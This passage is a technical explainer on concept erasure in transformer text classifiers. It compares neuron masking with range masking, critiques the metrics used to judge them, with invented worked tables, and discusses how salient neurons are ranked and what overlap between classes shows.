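# Steering text classifiers by changing neurons within activation ranges, and measuring the side effects

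## Text classifiers, neurons and concepts

A text classifier is a program that assigns a passage one label from a fixed list, such as Business or Sports for a news story. Most current classifiers are transformers, neural networks that turn the text into long lists of numbers, rework them in a series of layers, and compute the label from the result. Researchers can change some of these numbers while the classifier runs, either to control it or to find out how it works. One demanding version of this, usually called concept erasure, is to make the classifier stop recognising a single class while it treats all the others as before.

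Steering a text classifier away from one class by changing its neurons is hard because the same neuron often matters to several classes. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, proposed changing a neuron's activation only when it lies in the range typical of the unwanted class. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, then tested that method and several others on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's activations as many features, with only a few active at once.

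### How a transformer carries a text

A transformer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. Every layer then updates each vector in two steps. An attention block gathers information from the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward block processes each vector on its own. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that, leaving out some rescaling steps, a vector x passes through a layer like this:

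y = x + attention(x, vectors of other tokens)

h = y + feedforward(y)

Each block adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. This view of the transformer is associated with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A layer's hidden state h at a given token is the value of this vector as it leaves the layer.

In the work discussed here, a neuron is one component of that hidden state, so the j-th neuron is the j-th number in the list, hⱼ. Its activation is the value it takes on a particular input, which can be positive or negative. Many other papers reserve "neuron" for a unit inside the feed-forward block. In the base version of BERT, a transformer from Google, the hidden state has 768 components and the feed-forward block has 3,072 units, according to Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*. A feed-forward unit operates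 within one layer and contributes to the residual stream, while a coordinate of the residual stream runs through the whole network, and every block takes it as input and can add to it.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) report in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that individual coordinates of the stream are special in practice. Theory gives some reason to doubt that single coordinates mean anything, because the blocks read and write the stream through learned matrices, and rotating the coordinate system and the matrices together would give nearly the same network. The paper tentatively attributes the special coordinates to Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. It is therefore reasonable to study residual-stream neurons one by one, though nothing in the architecture guarantees that a concept will line up with any of them.

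### How three models produce a label

BERT puts a special token, called CLS for "classification", in front of every input. Attention in BERT runs in both directions, so the CLS position can collect information from the whole text. A classification head, a matrix of weights with one row per class, turns the final CLS vector into scores. The score of class k is a weighted sum of neuron activations, wₖ₁h₁ + wₖ₂h₂ + …, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Haider and colleagues used BERT models and DistilBERT models (DistilBERT is a smaller model based on BERT) from the Hugging Face repository that others had already fine-tuned, or trained further on a labelled dataset.

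*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites evidence that other tokens and intermediate layers hold useful context missing from the CLS vector. Editing the CLS vector does not change the other tokens' vectors at that layer, so if more layers follow, attention can copy information from them into the CLS vector again.

GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, predicts the next token at each position. It can attend only to tokens on the left, so only the last position can draw on the full text. Haider and colleagues turned it into a classifier by fine-tuning it for three passes through each dataset. Each training sequence consisted of the text, a separator token, the class label and an end marker. They added each label to the vocabulary as a single token and computed the training loss on that token alone. Given a new text and a separator, the fine-tuned model predicts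 a label as its next token.

Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with about three billion parameters, was not trained on these tasks. The researchers put a few labelled examples in the prompt and had the model complete the label for a new text. They then kept 2,000 texts per class, all of which the model had labelled correctly. Because of this selection, Llama's accuracy before any intervention is 100% on four of the five datasets listed below (AG-News, DBPedia-14, IMDB and SST2), so that figure doesn't measure the model's skill. On the fifth, Emotions, the paper's main results give a starting accuracy of about 82%, which is hard to reconcile with the same filter. BERT and GPT-2 start at about 95% on AG-News without this filtering. They also give the correct AG-News label an average probability of 0.93, compared with 0.74 for Llama, so Llama probably has less margin to lose when an intervention changes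 its hidden state.

In all three models, the researchers record and later change activations at the position that yields the label, which is the CLS token in BERT and the last token before the label in GPT-2 and Llama. These models are small by 2026 standards, and a single 24-gigabyte graphics card was enough for all the experiments.

The main experiments use five public datasets:

| Dataset | What the label describes | Classes | Example | Its label |
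|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | topic of a news item | 4 | "Wall St. Bears Claw Back Into the Black" | Business |
| Emotions | emotion in a short message | 6 | "i feel romantic too" | Love |
| DBPedia-14 | kind of thing an article is about | 14 | an entry on Abbott of Farnham, a British coachbuilder | Company |
| IMDB | verdict of a film review | 2 | "This is one of my favorite movies of all time" | Positive |
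| SST2 | sentiment of a short phrase | 2 | "badly-rendered cgi effects" | Negative |

The four AG-News classes are World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, and most examples below come from there.

### Concepts, and what a perfect erasure would do

A concept is a labelled category of input, usually a class of the dataset, though it can also be a property of single words, such as being a noun. The target concept is the one the intervention should suppress, and the other concepts in the same dataset are auxiliary concepts. For example, if the target is Business, the auxiliary concepts are World, Sports and Sci/Tech.

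A neuron that responds to more than one concept is polysemantic. To count such neurons, researchers generally rank neurons by some score of importance for each concept, call the top of each ranking salient, and look for neurons that are salient for more than one concept. Haider and colleagues compared the top 30% of GPT-2's neurons across classes. On IMDB, the positive and negative classes shared more than 60% of their salient neurons, while two random sets of that size would share about 30%. Fereidouni and colleagues used a stricter test on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They listed the 80 neurons with the highest mean activation for each class and counted those that appeared in every class's list. Nearly 9% appeared in the lists for all 14 classes of DBPedia, and around 38% in the lists for all four parts of speech tested.

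Those percentages are based on ranking neurons by the size of their activations. A neuron with large activations on every input will rank high for every class, even though it doesn't help tell the classes apart. The overlap therefore shows that the classes share highly ranked neurons, but not how much each class depends on them.

The goal itself has an exact statement, which both papers use. Let M(x) be the label that the original model gives to input x, and let c be the target concept. After an ideal erasure, the modified model M′ satisfies

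M′(x) ≠ M(x) if M(x) = c

M′(x) = M(x) if M(x) ≠ c

Erasing c requires the model to change its answer on every input it originally labelled c and keep its answer on all other inputs. This depends only on the model's original answers, whether or not they were correct. For example, if the original model labelled a sports story Business, erasing Business must change that answer, but if it labelled a business story World, that answer must stay the same.

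The ideal model never outputs c, but the condition doesn't specify what it should output instead, so a story previously classified as Business may be classified as World, Sports or Sci/Tech. With only two classes, the model must output the other one. Perfectly erasing Positive on IMDB therefore produces a model that labels every review Negative, which makes the binary datasets a rather odd test of whether an intervention is selective.

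Deleting the Business row from BERT's classification head would also meet the condition. Every story previously classified as Business would go to its runner-up class, and all other answers would stay the same. But this is trivial and would teach us nothing about the network. The interesting problem is to meet the condition by changing the hidden state. Haider and colleagues use erasure as a diagnostic, on the reasoning that if certain internal values carry a concept, removing them should damage the model's performance on that concept and have little other effect.

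### Switching whole neurons off

The simplest intervention is neuron masking, which sets the neurons most important to the target concept to zero on every input, whatever their values. The technique predates its use on transformers. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) studied single dimensions of the hidden vectors in translation and language models built from LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. They ranked the neurons, set them to zero from the top or the bottom, and measured the damage. BLEU, a standard score of translation quality, fell by 15 to 20 points when they zeroed the top 50 neurons of a translation model (2.5% of the total), and by about half a point when they zeroed the bottom 50.

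In the same study, one neuron took a high positive value on the present-tense verb "Supports" and a high negative value on "misappropriated", a past form, so setting that neuron to zero removes its information about both. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) extended this research to transformers and found that some categories, such as verbs, are spread over many neurons, while others, such as interjections, are spread over fewer.

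Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tried zeroing neurons and gave it up, although the paper is often cited as a precedent for the method. They wanted to change one grammatical property of a word, such as its tense, in a multilingual BERT while keeping the word itself. In most of their set-ups, they could zero 200 to 400 of a layer's 768 neurons with no effect on the output. When they zeroed 600 or 700, the model mostly predicted stray punctuation. They had far more success shifting each selected neuron by the difference between its average values for the two grammatical forms. For Spanish gender, shifting 50 neurons in an early layer produced the intended kind of change in 37% of predictions, while zeroing the same number, chosen by the same ranking, produced it in none.

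Their task was harder than erasing a class because it required a particular new answer, so zeroing's failure there does not directly imply that it would fail on classifiers. Like zeroing, their shift changes a selected neuron in the same way whether or not its current value is typical of the target concept.

A made-up example shows how this harms a second class. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 3 on Business texts and about 6 on Sci/Tech texts, and the classifier adds this activation to the scores of only those two classes. The other neurons supply the rest of each score, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score.

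| Text | Neuron | Business | Sci/Tech | World | Sports | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business story, unmodified | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Business |
| Business story, masked | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | World |
| Sci/Tech story, unmodified | 6 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0 | Sci/Tech |
| Sci/Tech story, masked | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | World |

With Business as the target, masking the neuron works as intended on the first story. The Business score falls from 5 to 2, and the classifier labels the story World instead. But the neuron also contributed 6 of the Sci/Tech story's 7 points, so masking it changes that story's label to World too. Under the ideal condition, the Sci/Tech label should not have changed.

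In a real network, usually no single neuron decides the answer, and other neurons can make up for a missing one. To counter this, the experiments mask many neurons at once. Haider and colleagues select half of a layer's neurons in BERT and GPT-2 and 30% in Llama, and a selection that large is bound to include many that other classes depend on.

The toy neuron's activation was 3 on the Business story and 6 on the Sci/Tech story, but masking set it to zero on both. Setting it to zero only when its activation was close to 3 would still have changed the prediction for the Business story to World, without affecting the Sci/Tech story. Range masking applies this kind of rule to every selected neuron.

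## How control and side effects are measured

An ideal erasure changes every prediction of the target concept and leaves all others unchanged. Real interventions do neither perfectly, so researchers measure how much they suppress the target and how much else they change. The table below gives invented results for an AG-News classifier before and after an intervention to erase the Business class.

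| | Business (target) | World | Sports | Sci/Tech | Mean of auxiliary concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy after | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Change in accuracy | −0.80 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.25 | −0.10 |
| Confidence before | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Confidence after | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Change in confidence | −0.70 | −0.06 | −0.03 | −0.24 | −0.11 |

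Accuracy is the share of a class's texts that the model labels correctly, and confidence is the average probability it gives to the correct label. Haider and colleagues report the change in both for the target concept (here −0.80 and −0.70) and the average change over the auxiliary concepts (here −0.10 and −0.11). A good intervention greatly reduces accuracy and confidence for the target concept and keeps the average changes for the auxiliary concepts close to zero.

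They also check what happens to Llama outside the classification task, starting with its perplexity on Wikipedia text. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, each based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of one in seven would have a perplexity of 7, which is about Llama's perplexity before the intervention. The other check is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Llama answers 53% of its questions correctly before the intervention. If the invented intervention raised perplexity from 7.0 to 8.5 and lowered the MMLU score from 0.53 to 0.51, the changes would be +1.5 and −0.02.

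### What the individual numbers can hide

An intervention can sharply lower a model's confidence while barely changing its accuracy. When Haider and colleagues masked half of a BERT layer's neurons to erase one DBPedia class, the model's accuracy on that class fell by only 0.001, while its confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.19. DBPedia has 14 classes, so a label with a probability of 0.19 still wins if the other 13 share the remaining 0.81 fairly evenly, at about 0.06 each. Accuracy alone would therefore show almost no effect, even though the drop in confidence suggests the intervention came close to working.

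A class's accuracy also doesn't fall when texts from other classes wrongly receive its label. In one test on an early layer of GPT-2, neuron masking meant to suppress one emotion raised accuracy on that emotion from 0.93 to 0.99, while average accuracy on the other five fell from 0.93 to 0.11. The damaged model probably gave almost every text the target emotion's label.

An average over the auxiliary concepts can hide a large loss in one class. In the invented table, the mean loss of 0.10 comes mostly from Sci/Tech, which lost 0.25. In their main results, Haider and colleagues also average over the choice of target, using a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values. For range masking in GPT-2 on Emotions, they report an average auxiliary loss of 4.4 percentage points. The plain average of the six underlying results is 7.6 points, because it includes one in which the other classes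 lost 28 points.

Increases in perplexity are hard to compare between models, because a rise of 1.5 is a 21% increase from a baseline of 7 but only 5% from a baseline of 30. Perplexity also mixes intended and unintended effects. Wikipedia contains many articles about companies, and a model that has lost the concept of a company should predict those articles a little worse.

The MMLU changes need even more caution. Every change that Haider and colleagues list for individual classes is a multiple of 0.005, which suggests that they used about 200 of the roughly 14,000 questions in the full test. If so, the drop from 0.53 to 0.51 in the invented example would amount to four questions. Some interventions appear to improve MMLU by 0.01 to 0.03, but those gains are probably noise, because suppressing a news topic or a type of article is unlikely to make a model more knowledgeable. A large loss,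 such as 0.2, would still be informative.

### The combined score

Fereidouni and colleagues combine the effects on target and auxiliary concepts into one number. If D is the drop on the target concept and D′ is the average drop on the auxiliary concepts, then

Δ = D − D′

They calculate this separately for accuracy and confidence. The invented intervention scores 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 on accuracy and 0.70 − 0.11 = 0.59 on confidence. Haider and colleagues also use Δ, but for a simple change from the baseline, so the same intervention could have a Δ of −0.80 in their tables and 0.70 in the later paper.

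The score is zero if an intervention does nothing, but also if it destroys accuracy on every concept. The second case occurred when Fereidouni and colleagues switched off whole features of a sparse autoencoder to erase parts of speech in Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy fell by 0.676 on both the target and the auxiliary concepts, so the score was exactly zero. Total collapse would produce this exact match, because if accuracy falls to zero on every class, both drops, averaged over all choices of target, equal the model's average starting accuracy. Perplexity rose by only 1.7, so a reader who saw just the score and the perplexity could easily mistake this for a weak intervention. The separate drops are in the paper's appendix.

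Even a respectable score is ambiguous. A model that loses 0.90 in accuracy on the target and 0.50 elsewhere scores 0.40, although it is badly damaged. A model that loses 0.40 on the target and nothing elsewhere gets the same score, but still recognises the target much of the time. If accuracy elsewhere does not improve, the score cannot exceed the target's starting accuracy, which differs between models.

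Gains on the auxiliary concepts can also raise the score. In an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, switching off whole features on Emotions lowered confidence on the target by 0.329 and raised it on the auxiliary concepts by 0.415. The score is therefore 0.329 − (−0.415) = 0.744, the best confidence score of the five methods tested on those features. More than half of it comes from the higher confidence on auxiliary texts, which the intervention was supposed to leave unchanged. Accuracy on the target fell by less than 0.10.

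With two classes, erasing one unavoidably raises auxiliary accuracy (accuracy on the other class) to some extent. When Haider and colleagues masked neurons in GPT-2 to erase one of the two IMDB classes, accuracy on that class fell from 0.965 to 0.030, and accuracy on the other rose from 0.940 to 0.990. The original model had mislabelled 6% of the other class's reviews as the target class. Forcing it off that label corrects these mistakes, so auxiliary accuracy could rise by up to 0.06, close to the observed 0.05. These figures can't show whether masking removed the target class precisely or only biased the model towards the other label.

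### Which texts are tested, and how often

Accuracy is measured against the dataset's labels, whereas the formal goal of erasure is defined by the model's own earlier answers. If an intervention meant to erase Business changes the model's answer for a Sports story from World to Sci/Tech, it has changed an answer it should have preserved, but accuracy stays the same because both answers are wrong. A more direct measure would count how many of the model's original Business answers changed and how many of its other answers stayed the same.

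For Llama, the two comparisons mostly give the same result, because Haider and colleagues kept only texts that the model had labelled correctly. Any later loss of accuracy therefore measures how many answers changed. The sample leaves out the texts Llama found hardest, although it still includes borderline texts that Llama got right. The results may therefore not carry over to all the texts a deployed classifier would encounter. The odd starting accuracy on Emotions may come from a different sample, since the paper's tests of another intervention start at 1.000 on that dataset.

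Neither study gives error bars. Fereidouni and colleagues report a single run for each result, and say that repeating the runs on some datasets, such as AG-News, gave identical outcomes. This is reassuring about the code, but masking involves no randomness once the texts and neurons are fixed, so the repeats don't show how much the results would vary with other texts. Small differences between methods therefore mean little. On Emotions, for example, range masking and neuron masking of Gemma's own neurons have combined accuracy scores of 0.036 and 0.038 on a test set of 2,000 texts.

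### Suppressing an answer or removing information

All of these measures depend on the model's output. A model can stop answering Business while its hidden state still contains everything needed to identify a business story. In the extreme case, deleting the Business row from BERT's classification head removes that answer but leaves the hidden state unchanged.

Researchers test for remaining information by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the hidden state. If a probe can still separate Business from the other classes after the intervention, the intervention has suppressed the answer without removing the concept. Neither range study reports such a test. Both also leave the other tokens' vectors unedited, so any information in those vectors remains.

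Range masking might give a probe new information about the class. It sets a neuron's activation to zero when the value is typical of Business, so the modified vector for a business story should contain more exact zeros than the one for a sports story. A probe trained on the modified vectors could learn to count those zeros. Neuron masking zeroes the same neurons on every text, so its zeros can't help a probe tell classes apart.

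Earlier work on erasure concentrated on removing information. Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict a property, deletes the direction in the hidden state that the classifier uses, and repeats the process with a new classifier. If w is that direction, scaled to length one, each round replaces the hidden state h with

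h′ = h − (w · h)w

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues built a behavioural test on this, called amnesic probing. They erased a property and checked whether the model's predictions changed. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. If random deletion changes the predictions as much, the change is not evidence that the model was using the property. LEACE, a method from 2023, replaced INLP's repeated rounds with a single formula. It prevents any linear classifier from recovering the property while changing the hidden state as little as possible, though a nonlinear classifier may still recover it.

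### Completeness and selectivity

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, use probes to score both the intended effect and the side effects. They train these probes on separate data from the intervention. Completeness measures how thoroughly the intervention transforms the target property, and selectivity measures how little it affects other properties. For an intervention that removes a property with k possible values, the probe should end up with no preference between them:

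completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × δ(probe's output after, even split)

selectivity = 1 − δ(other probe's output after, its output before) / m

Here δ is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and m rescales selectivity to between 0 and 1. Suppose that after an attempt to remove grammatical number, the probe still assigns 90% probability to singular and 10% to plural. The distance from an even split is 0.4, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If a probe for another property moves from 80/20 to 70/30, the distance is 0.1 and m is 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.875. Reliability, the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, is then about 0.33.

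Canby and colleagues tested six interventions on BERT, which had to choose the verb form in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". The target property was the number (singular or plural) of the subject (boy), and the other property was the number of a non-subject noun just before the verb (keys). Some interventions remove the subject's number, while others try to switch it between singular and plural. The table shows results for four of them in BERT's last layer, each at its most reliable setting.

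| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | flips the property by moving the hidden state across INLP's class boundaries | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | flips the property using the gradient of a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | removes the directions that linear classifiers use | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removes a small subspace containing the linear information | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

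The removal methods have low completeness, even though they were designed for removal. Canby and colleagues suggest that the idea of removal itself is the problem. No English sentence has a subject without number, so the probes were not trained on anything like the hidden states that removal produces. A probe test of masking would have the same difficulty, since no ordinary text produces a hidden state with half of its components at zero. A probe trained on unmodified states might fail on masked ones only because they differ from its training data. Training a new probe on the masked states would be a stricter test of whether the information is gone.

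The ranking of methods is less settled than the table suggests. In the final version of *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025) concluded that nonlinear interventions are almost always more reliable than linear ones. In the 2024 version, AlterRep, a linear method, ranked first in BERT's last three layers. The 2025 abstract also omits the earlier conclusion that removal is far less reliable than flipping. Both versions report a trade-off between completeness and selectivity.

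Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) later applied the scheme to generative models in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Without using a probe, their intervention moves the hidden state in the direction that most increases the score of a wanted token, such as "are", relative to an unwanted one, such as "is". They report that it is more reliable than earlier methods. In the last layer, that direction is the difference between the two tokens' rows in the output matrix, so the intervention is almost guaranteed to change the answer. This is a good reason to check the hidden state with separate probes too.

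Reliability shares some weaknesses with the combined score. Doing nothing gives low completeness and destroying everything gives low selectivity. Reliability is low in both cases, so a reader needs the two components to tell them apart. But because reliability is a harmonic mean, it favours balance. Scores of 0.75 and 0.75 give a reliability of 0.75, while 0.5 and 1.0 give 0.67. The combined score, which subtracts side effects from the intended effect, would rate these two pairs equally.

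### Cause, isolation and targeted probe perturbation

RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues released in 2024, tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing others. The intervention copies part of the hidden state from one input to another, such as copying the part thought to encode Tokyo's country into a prompt about Paris. The cause score measures how often the model then places Paris in Japan, and the isolation score measures how often its answers about other attributes, such as the language spoken in Paris, stay the same. As in Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, the model must produce a particular new answer, so a model that broke down would get a low cause score. In an erasure test, the same breakdown would look like successful suppression of the target.

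Targeted probe perturbation, part of the SAEBench suite for sparse autoencoders, is closer to the range experiments. It trains a probe for each class and switches off the features most relevant to one class. The score is the drop in that class's probe accuracy minus the average drop for the other classes' probes. The combined score of Fereidouni and colleagues uses the same subtraction, but on the model's answers. Because targeted probe perturbation uses probes instead, it gives evidence about the information in the hidden state. Like the combined score, it can be zero either when switching off the features has no effect or when it destroys the information about every class.

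### Controls missing from the range studies

Neither range study reports results for a random selection of neurons of the same size, which would be the equivalent of amnesic probing's random directions. Haider and colleagues mask up to half of a layer, and masking that many neurons could lower accuracy whichever ones they chose. They do compare several rules for ranking neurons, and equally large selections differ greatly in how much they harm the target, so the choice of neurons clearly matters.

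Range masking needs a further control because it changes only the activations inside the range, and therefore fewer than neuron masking does. Changing fewer activations could explain some of its advantage on auxiliary concepts, even if the ranges don't correspond to concepts. One could test this by setting the same neurons to zero equally often, but on randomly chosen inputs. If range masking still did less harm to auxiliary concepts for the same drop in performance on the target concept, the position of the range would be the better explanation.

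Neither study reports which answers replace the erased ones. A table of original labels against new labels would show whether business stories move to a plausible alternative, all move to the same class, or receive no valid label. Llama could plausibly give no valid label, because it can output any token. In one DBPedia test with neuron masking, its accuracy fell to 0.005 on the target class and 0.019 on the other 13 classes. A model that always picked one of the 14 labels without using the text would average 1/14, or 0.071, across the classes, however often it picked each label. Llama's average was about 0.018, which suggests that many of its answers were not class labels.

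## Choosing which neurons to change

Neuron masking and range masking both start from a list of salient neurons for the target concept, so a poor list would weaken either method. To build the list, Haider and colleagues run labelled training texts through the model, store the hidden state for each text, and group the hidden states by class. They then score every neuron for its salience to that concept and select the top 20% to 50%, depending on the experiment.

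### Three scoring rules

They tried three ways of scoring. The simplest, max activation, is an average despite its name. It scores neuron j for concept c by the typical size of its activation on texts of that class:

max score = mean of |h(j)| over the texts of class c

The rule uses absolute values because strongly negative activations can matter as much as strongly positive ones.

The probe rule, which comes from the work of Dalvi and colleagues, trains a linear probe to predict the class. The probe learns a weight w(j, c) for each neuron and class, and the neuron's score is |w(j, c)|. An elastic-net penalty keeps the weights in check, so training minimises

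prediction error + λ₁ × (sum of |w|) + λ₂ × (sum of w²)

The λ₁ penalty pushes unneeded weights to zero, and the λ₂ penalty spreads weight over neurons that carry the same information.

Probeless, from Antverg and Belinkov, needs no classifier. If q(j, a) is neuron j's mean activation on class a, then

probeless score = sum of |q(j, a) − q(j, b)| over all pairs of classes a and b

As Haider and colleagues print it, the formula contains no target concept, so it would give one ranking for the whole dataset, and the same neurons would be salient for Business and for Sports. But their pseudocode applies it to two groups of vectors, one from the target class and one from all other texts. With only two groups, the formula reduces to the difference between their means.

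The table applies these rules to four neurons, with Business as the target class. The neurons and their probe weights are invented. The columns for the four classes give mean activations. No neuron changes sign within a class, so each neuron's max score equals the absolute value of its Business mean.

| Neuron | Business | World | Sports | Sci/Tech | Max | Probe | Probeless, all pairs | Probeless, Business against the rest |
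|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 21 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0.3 | 26 | 0.67 |

A different neuron scores highest in each column. Max ranks A first, although A has the same value for every class. The probe ranks C first because C is active only on Business texts and its values are so small that it needs a large weight to have any influence. The all-pairs version of probeless ranks D first, although D is mainly a Sports neuron, and the version that compares Business with the rest ranks B first.

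Setting C to zero affects only Business texts, but it moves their hidden states by just 0.5, which may not be enough to change the label. Setting A to zero moves the hidden state of every text by 9.

Max has a built-in advantage when the intervention is zeroing. Setting a neuron to zero changes it by the size of its activation, so zeroing the neurons with the highest max scores changes the target class's hidden states most in total. This will probably suppress the target strongly, and may suppress much else. None of the rules accounts for how the rest of the model uses a neuron. Max does not use the weights of the classification head, and the probe rule uses only weights from a separate classifier.

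### The comparison on Emotions

Haider and colleagues tested the rules by masking the neurons each rule selected, nominally the top 30%, and measuring the effect on the Emotions dataset. The figures are changes from the unmodified model.

| Model | Rule | Target accuracy | Auxiliary accuracy | Target confidence | Auxiliary confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Max | −0.735 | −0.103 | −0.739 | −0.103 |
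| GPT-2 | Probeless | −0.524 | −0.086 | −0.510 | −0.086 |
| GPT-2 | Probe | −0.052 | −0.018 | −0.036 | −0.049 |
| Llama | Max | −0.805 | −0.511 | −0.500 | −0.399 |
| Llama | Probeless | −0.751 | −0.751 | −0.292 | −0.272 |
| Llama | Probe | −0.177 | −0.169 | −0.145 | −0.096 |

The researchers chose max for their main experiments because it suppressed the target concept most and, they judged, did about as much damage to the auxiliary concepts as the other methods. In GPT-2, it also did the least damage relative to its effect. For every point of accuracy lost on the target emotion, the other emotions lost 0.14 points with max, 0.16 with probeless and 0.35 with the probe.

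Changing the neurons selected by the probe rule barely affected GPT-2. A probe learns which neurons are sufficient for a new classifier to recognise an emotion, but GPT-2 may rely on other neurons that carry the same information. The penalty on the probe's weights may also contribute, because if it pushes most of them close to zero, many neurons in the top 30% will be ranked almost arbitrarily.

I'd expect max to remain the strongest suppressor in a repeat,

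 but the size of its lead is uncertain. The GPT-2 figures for max match, to within 0.001, a result that the paper elsewhere describes as masking 50% of neurons. If 50% is correct, max may have had more neurons to work with than its rivals. For Llama, the paper gives two results for max on Emotions, both labelled 30%. The target losses are similar (0.805 and 0.795), but the auxiliary losses are 0.511 and 0.696. Differences between rules therefore need to be large to mean much.

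Another oddity in the probeless result for Llama is that the target and auxiliary losses are identical. A single ranking for the whole dataset would produce this, because masking would remove the same neurons whichever emotion was the target, making the two losses equal when averaged over all targets. The GPT-2 losses of 0.524 and 0.086 are too far apart to come from a single ranking, so the two models may have received different versions of the rule.

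### Why probeless replaced max for pronouns

Haider and colleagues also tried to suppress much narrower concepts in Llama: particular pronouns, punctuation marks, opening brackets and verb forms. For each concept, they took 500 samples from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and checked them by hand. They used 400 to rank neurons and estimate ranges, and the other 100 for testing. The probe rule did poorly in early trials, so they compared only max and probeless. They masked the top 20% of neurons for each pronoun concept.

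| Rule | Target accuracy | Auxiliary accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | −0.79 | −0.35 | +8.94 |
| Probeless | −0.73 | −0.24 | +2.03 |

Max suppressed the target slightly more than Probeless did, but it raised Llama's perplexity from about 7 to 16, while Probeless raised it to about 9. Probeless also did less harm to the other pronouns, so the researchers used it for all the narrow concepts.

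We would expect this if max selects many neurons like A in the toy example, whose activations are large on all text. Probeless gives such neurons a low score because their class means are similar. The experiments on news topics, emotions and article types still used max, so some of the perplexity damage from neuron masking may come from the choice of neurons. Repeating those experiments with probeless would show how much of range masking's advantage remains when the neurons are better chosen.

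### What overlap between classes means

Max also produces very similar lists for different classes, which explains why the lists for the two IMDB classes in GPT-2 overlap by more than 60%. Each list contains about 230 of the layer's 768 neurons, so the two share at least 138. Two random lists of that length would share about 69 neurons, rarely more than a dozen above or below that.

Shorter lists overlap too. Haider and colleagues found at least two neurons, numbers 480 and 675, in the top 5% for all four AG-News classes. If the four lists were unrelated, the expected number of shared neurons would be about 0.005.

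These overlaps are far larger than expected by chance, but some of the shared neurons may just have large activations on every input. Neuron 675 appears to be an example. It is salient for all four classes, but its activations on them overlap completely, so it can't distinguish them on its own. Neuron 480's activations are partly separable by class, which makes it a better candidate for a neuron that helps represent several concepts.

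Earlier research gives good reason to expect neurons like 675. Kovaleva and colleagues found in 2021 that BERT and similar models have a few outlier dimensions, which have unusually large normalisation parameters and occupy the same positions throughout the network. Disabling them badly damaged the models. In the same year, Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three "rogue" dimensions often dominate measures of similarity between hidden states, but that these were not the dimensions that mattered most to the models' behaviour. The two studies leave some doubt about how important outliers are, but max would tend to rank them highly for every class either way.

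Timkey and van Schijndel's remedy was to standardise each dimension by subtracting its overall mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Ranking neurons by standardised activation would remove the advantage of neurons whose activations are always large. If the two IMDB lists still shared 60% of their neurons after that, the case for shared concepts would be much stronger.

Shared vocabulary can also create overlap. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied feed-forward units that respond to both senses of a word such as "bank". Across nine models, the activations were more alike for pairs of sentences that used the same word with different meanings than for pairs that used different words with the same meaning. A unit that seems to combine finance with rivers may therefore just be responding to the word "bank".

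In GPT-2, the influence of word form relative to meaning fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late ones, where 1 would mean that word form explains all of the overlap. Haider and colleagues intervene late in the network, so word form is probably a smaller problem for their lists than outliers are.

To find units that do separate two senses, Ait Hou and Hwa used a score that corrects for scale:

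selectivity = |mean on sense A − mean on sense B| / pooled standard deviation

They then replaced the activations of selected units in GPT-2 with their average values. Doing this to units selective for sense B raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with sense B and by 0.10 on sentences with sense A. For units selective for sense A, the corresponding changes were 0.55 and −0.10. That result is less convincing, because changing random units moved perplexity by −0.64 and −0.32. The large effect on sense B still suggests that a scale-corrected difference can find units with a selective role, and it would be worth trying as a fourth rule in the range experiments.

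### Are neurons the right unit?

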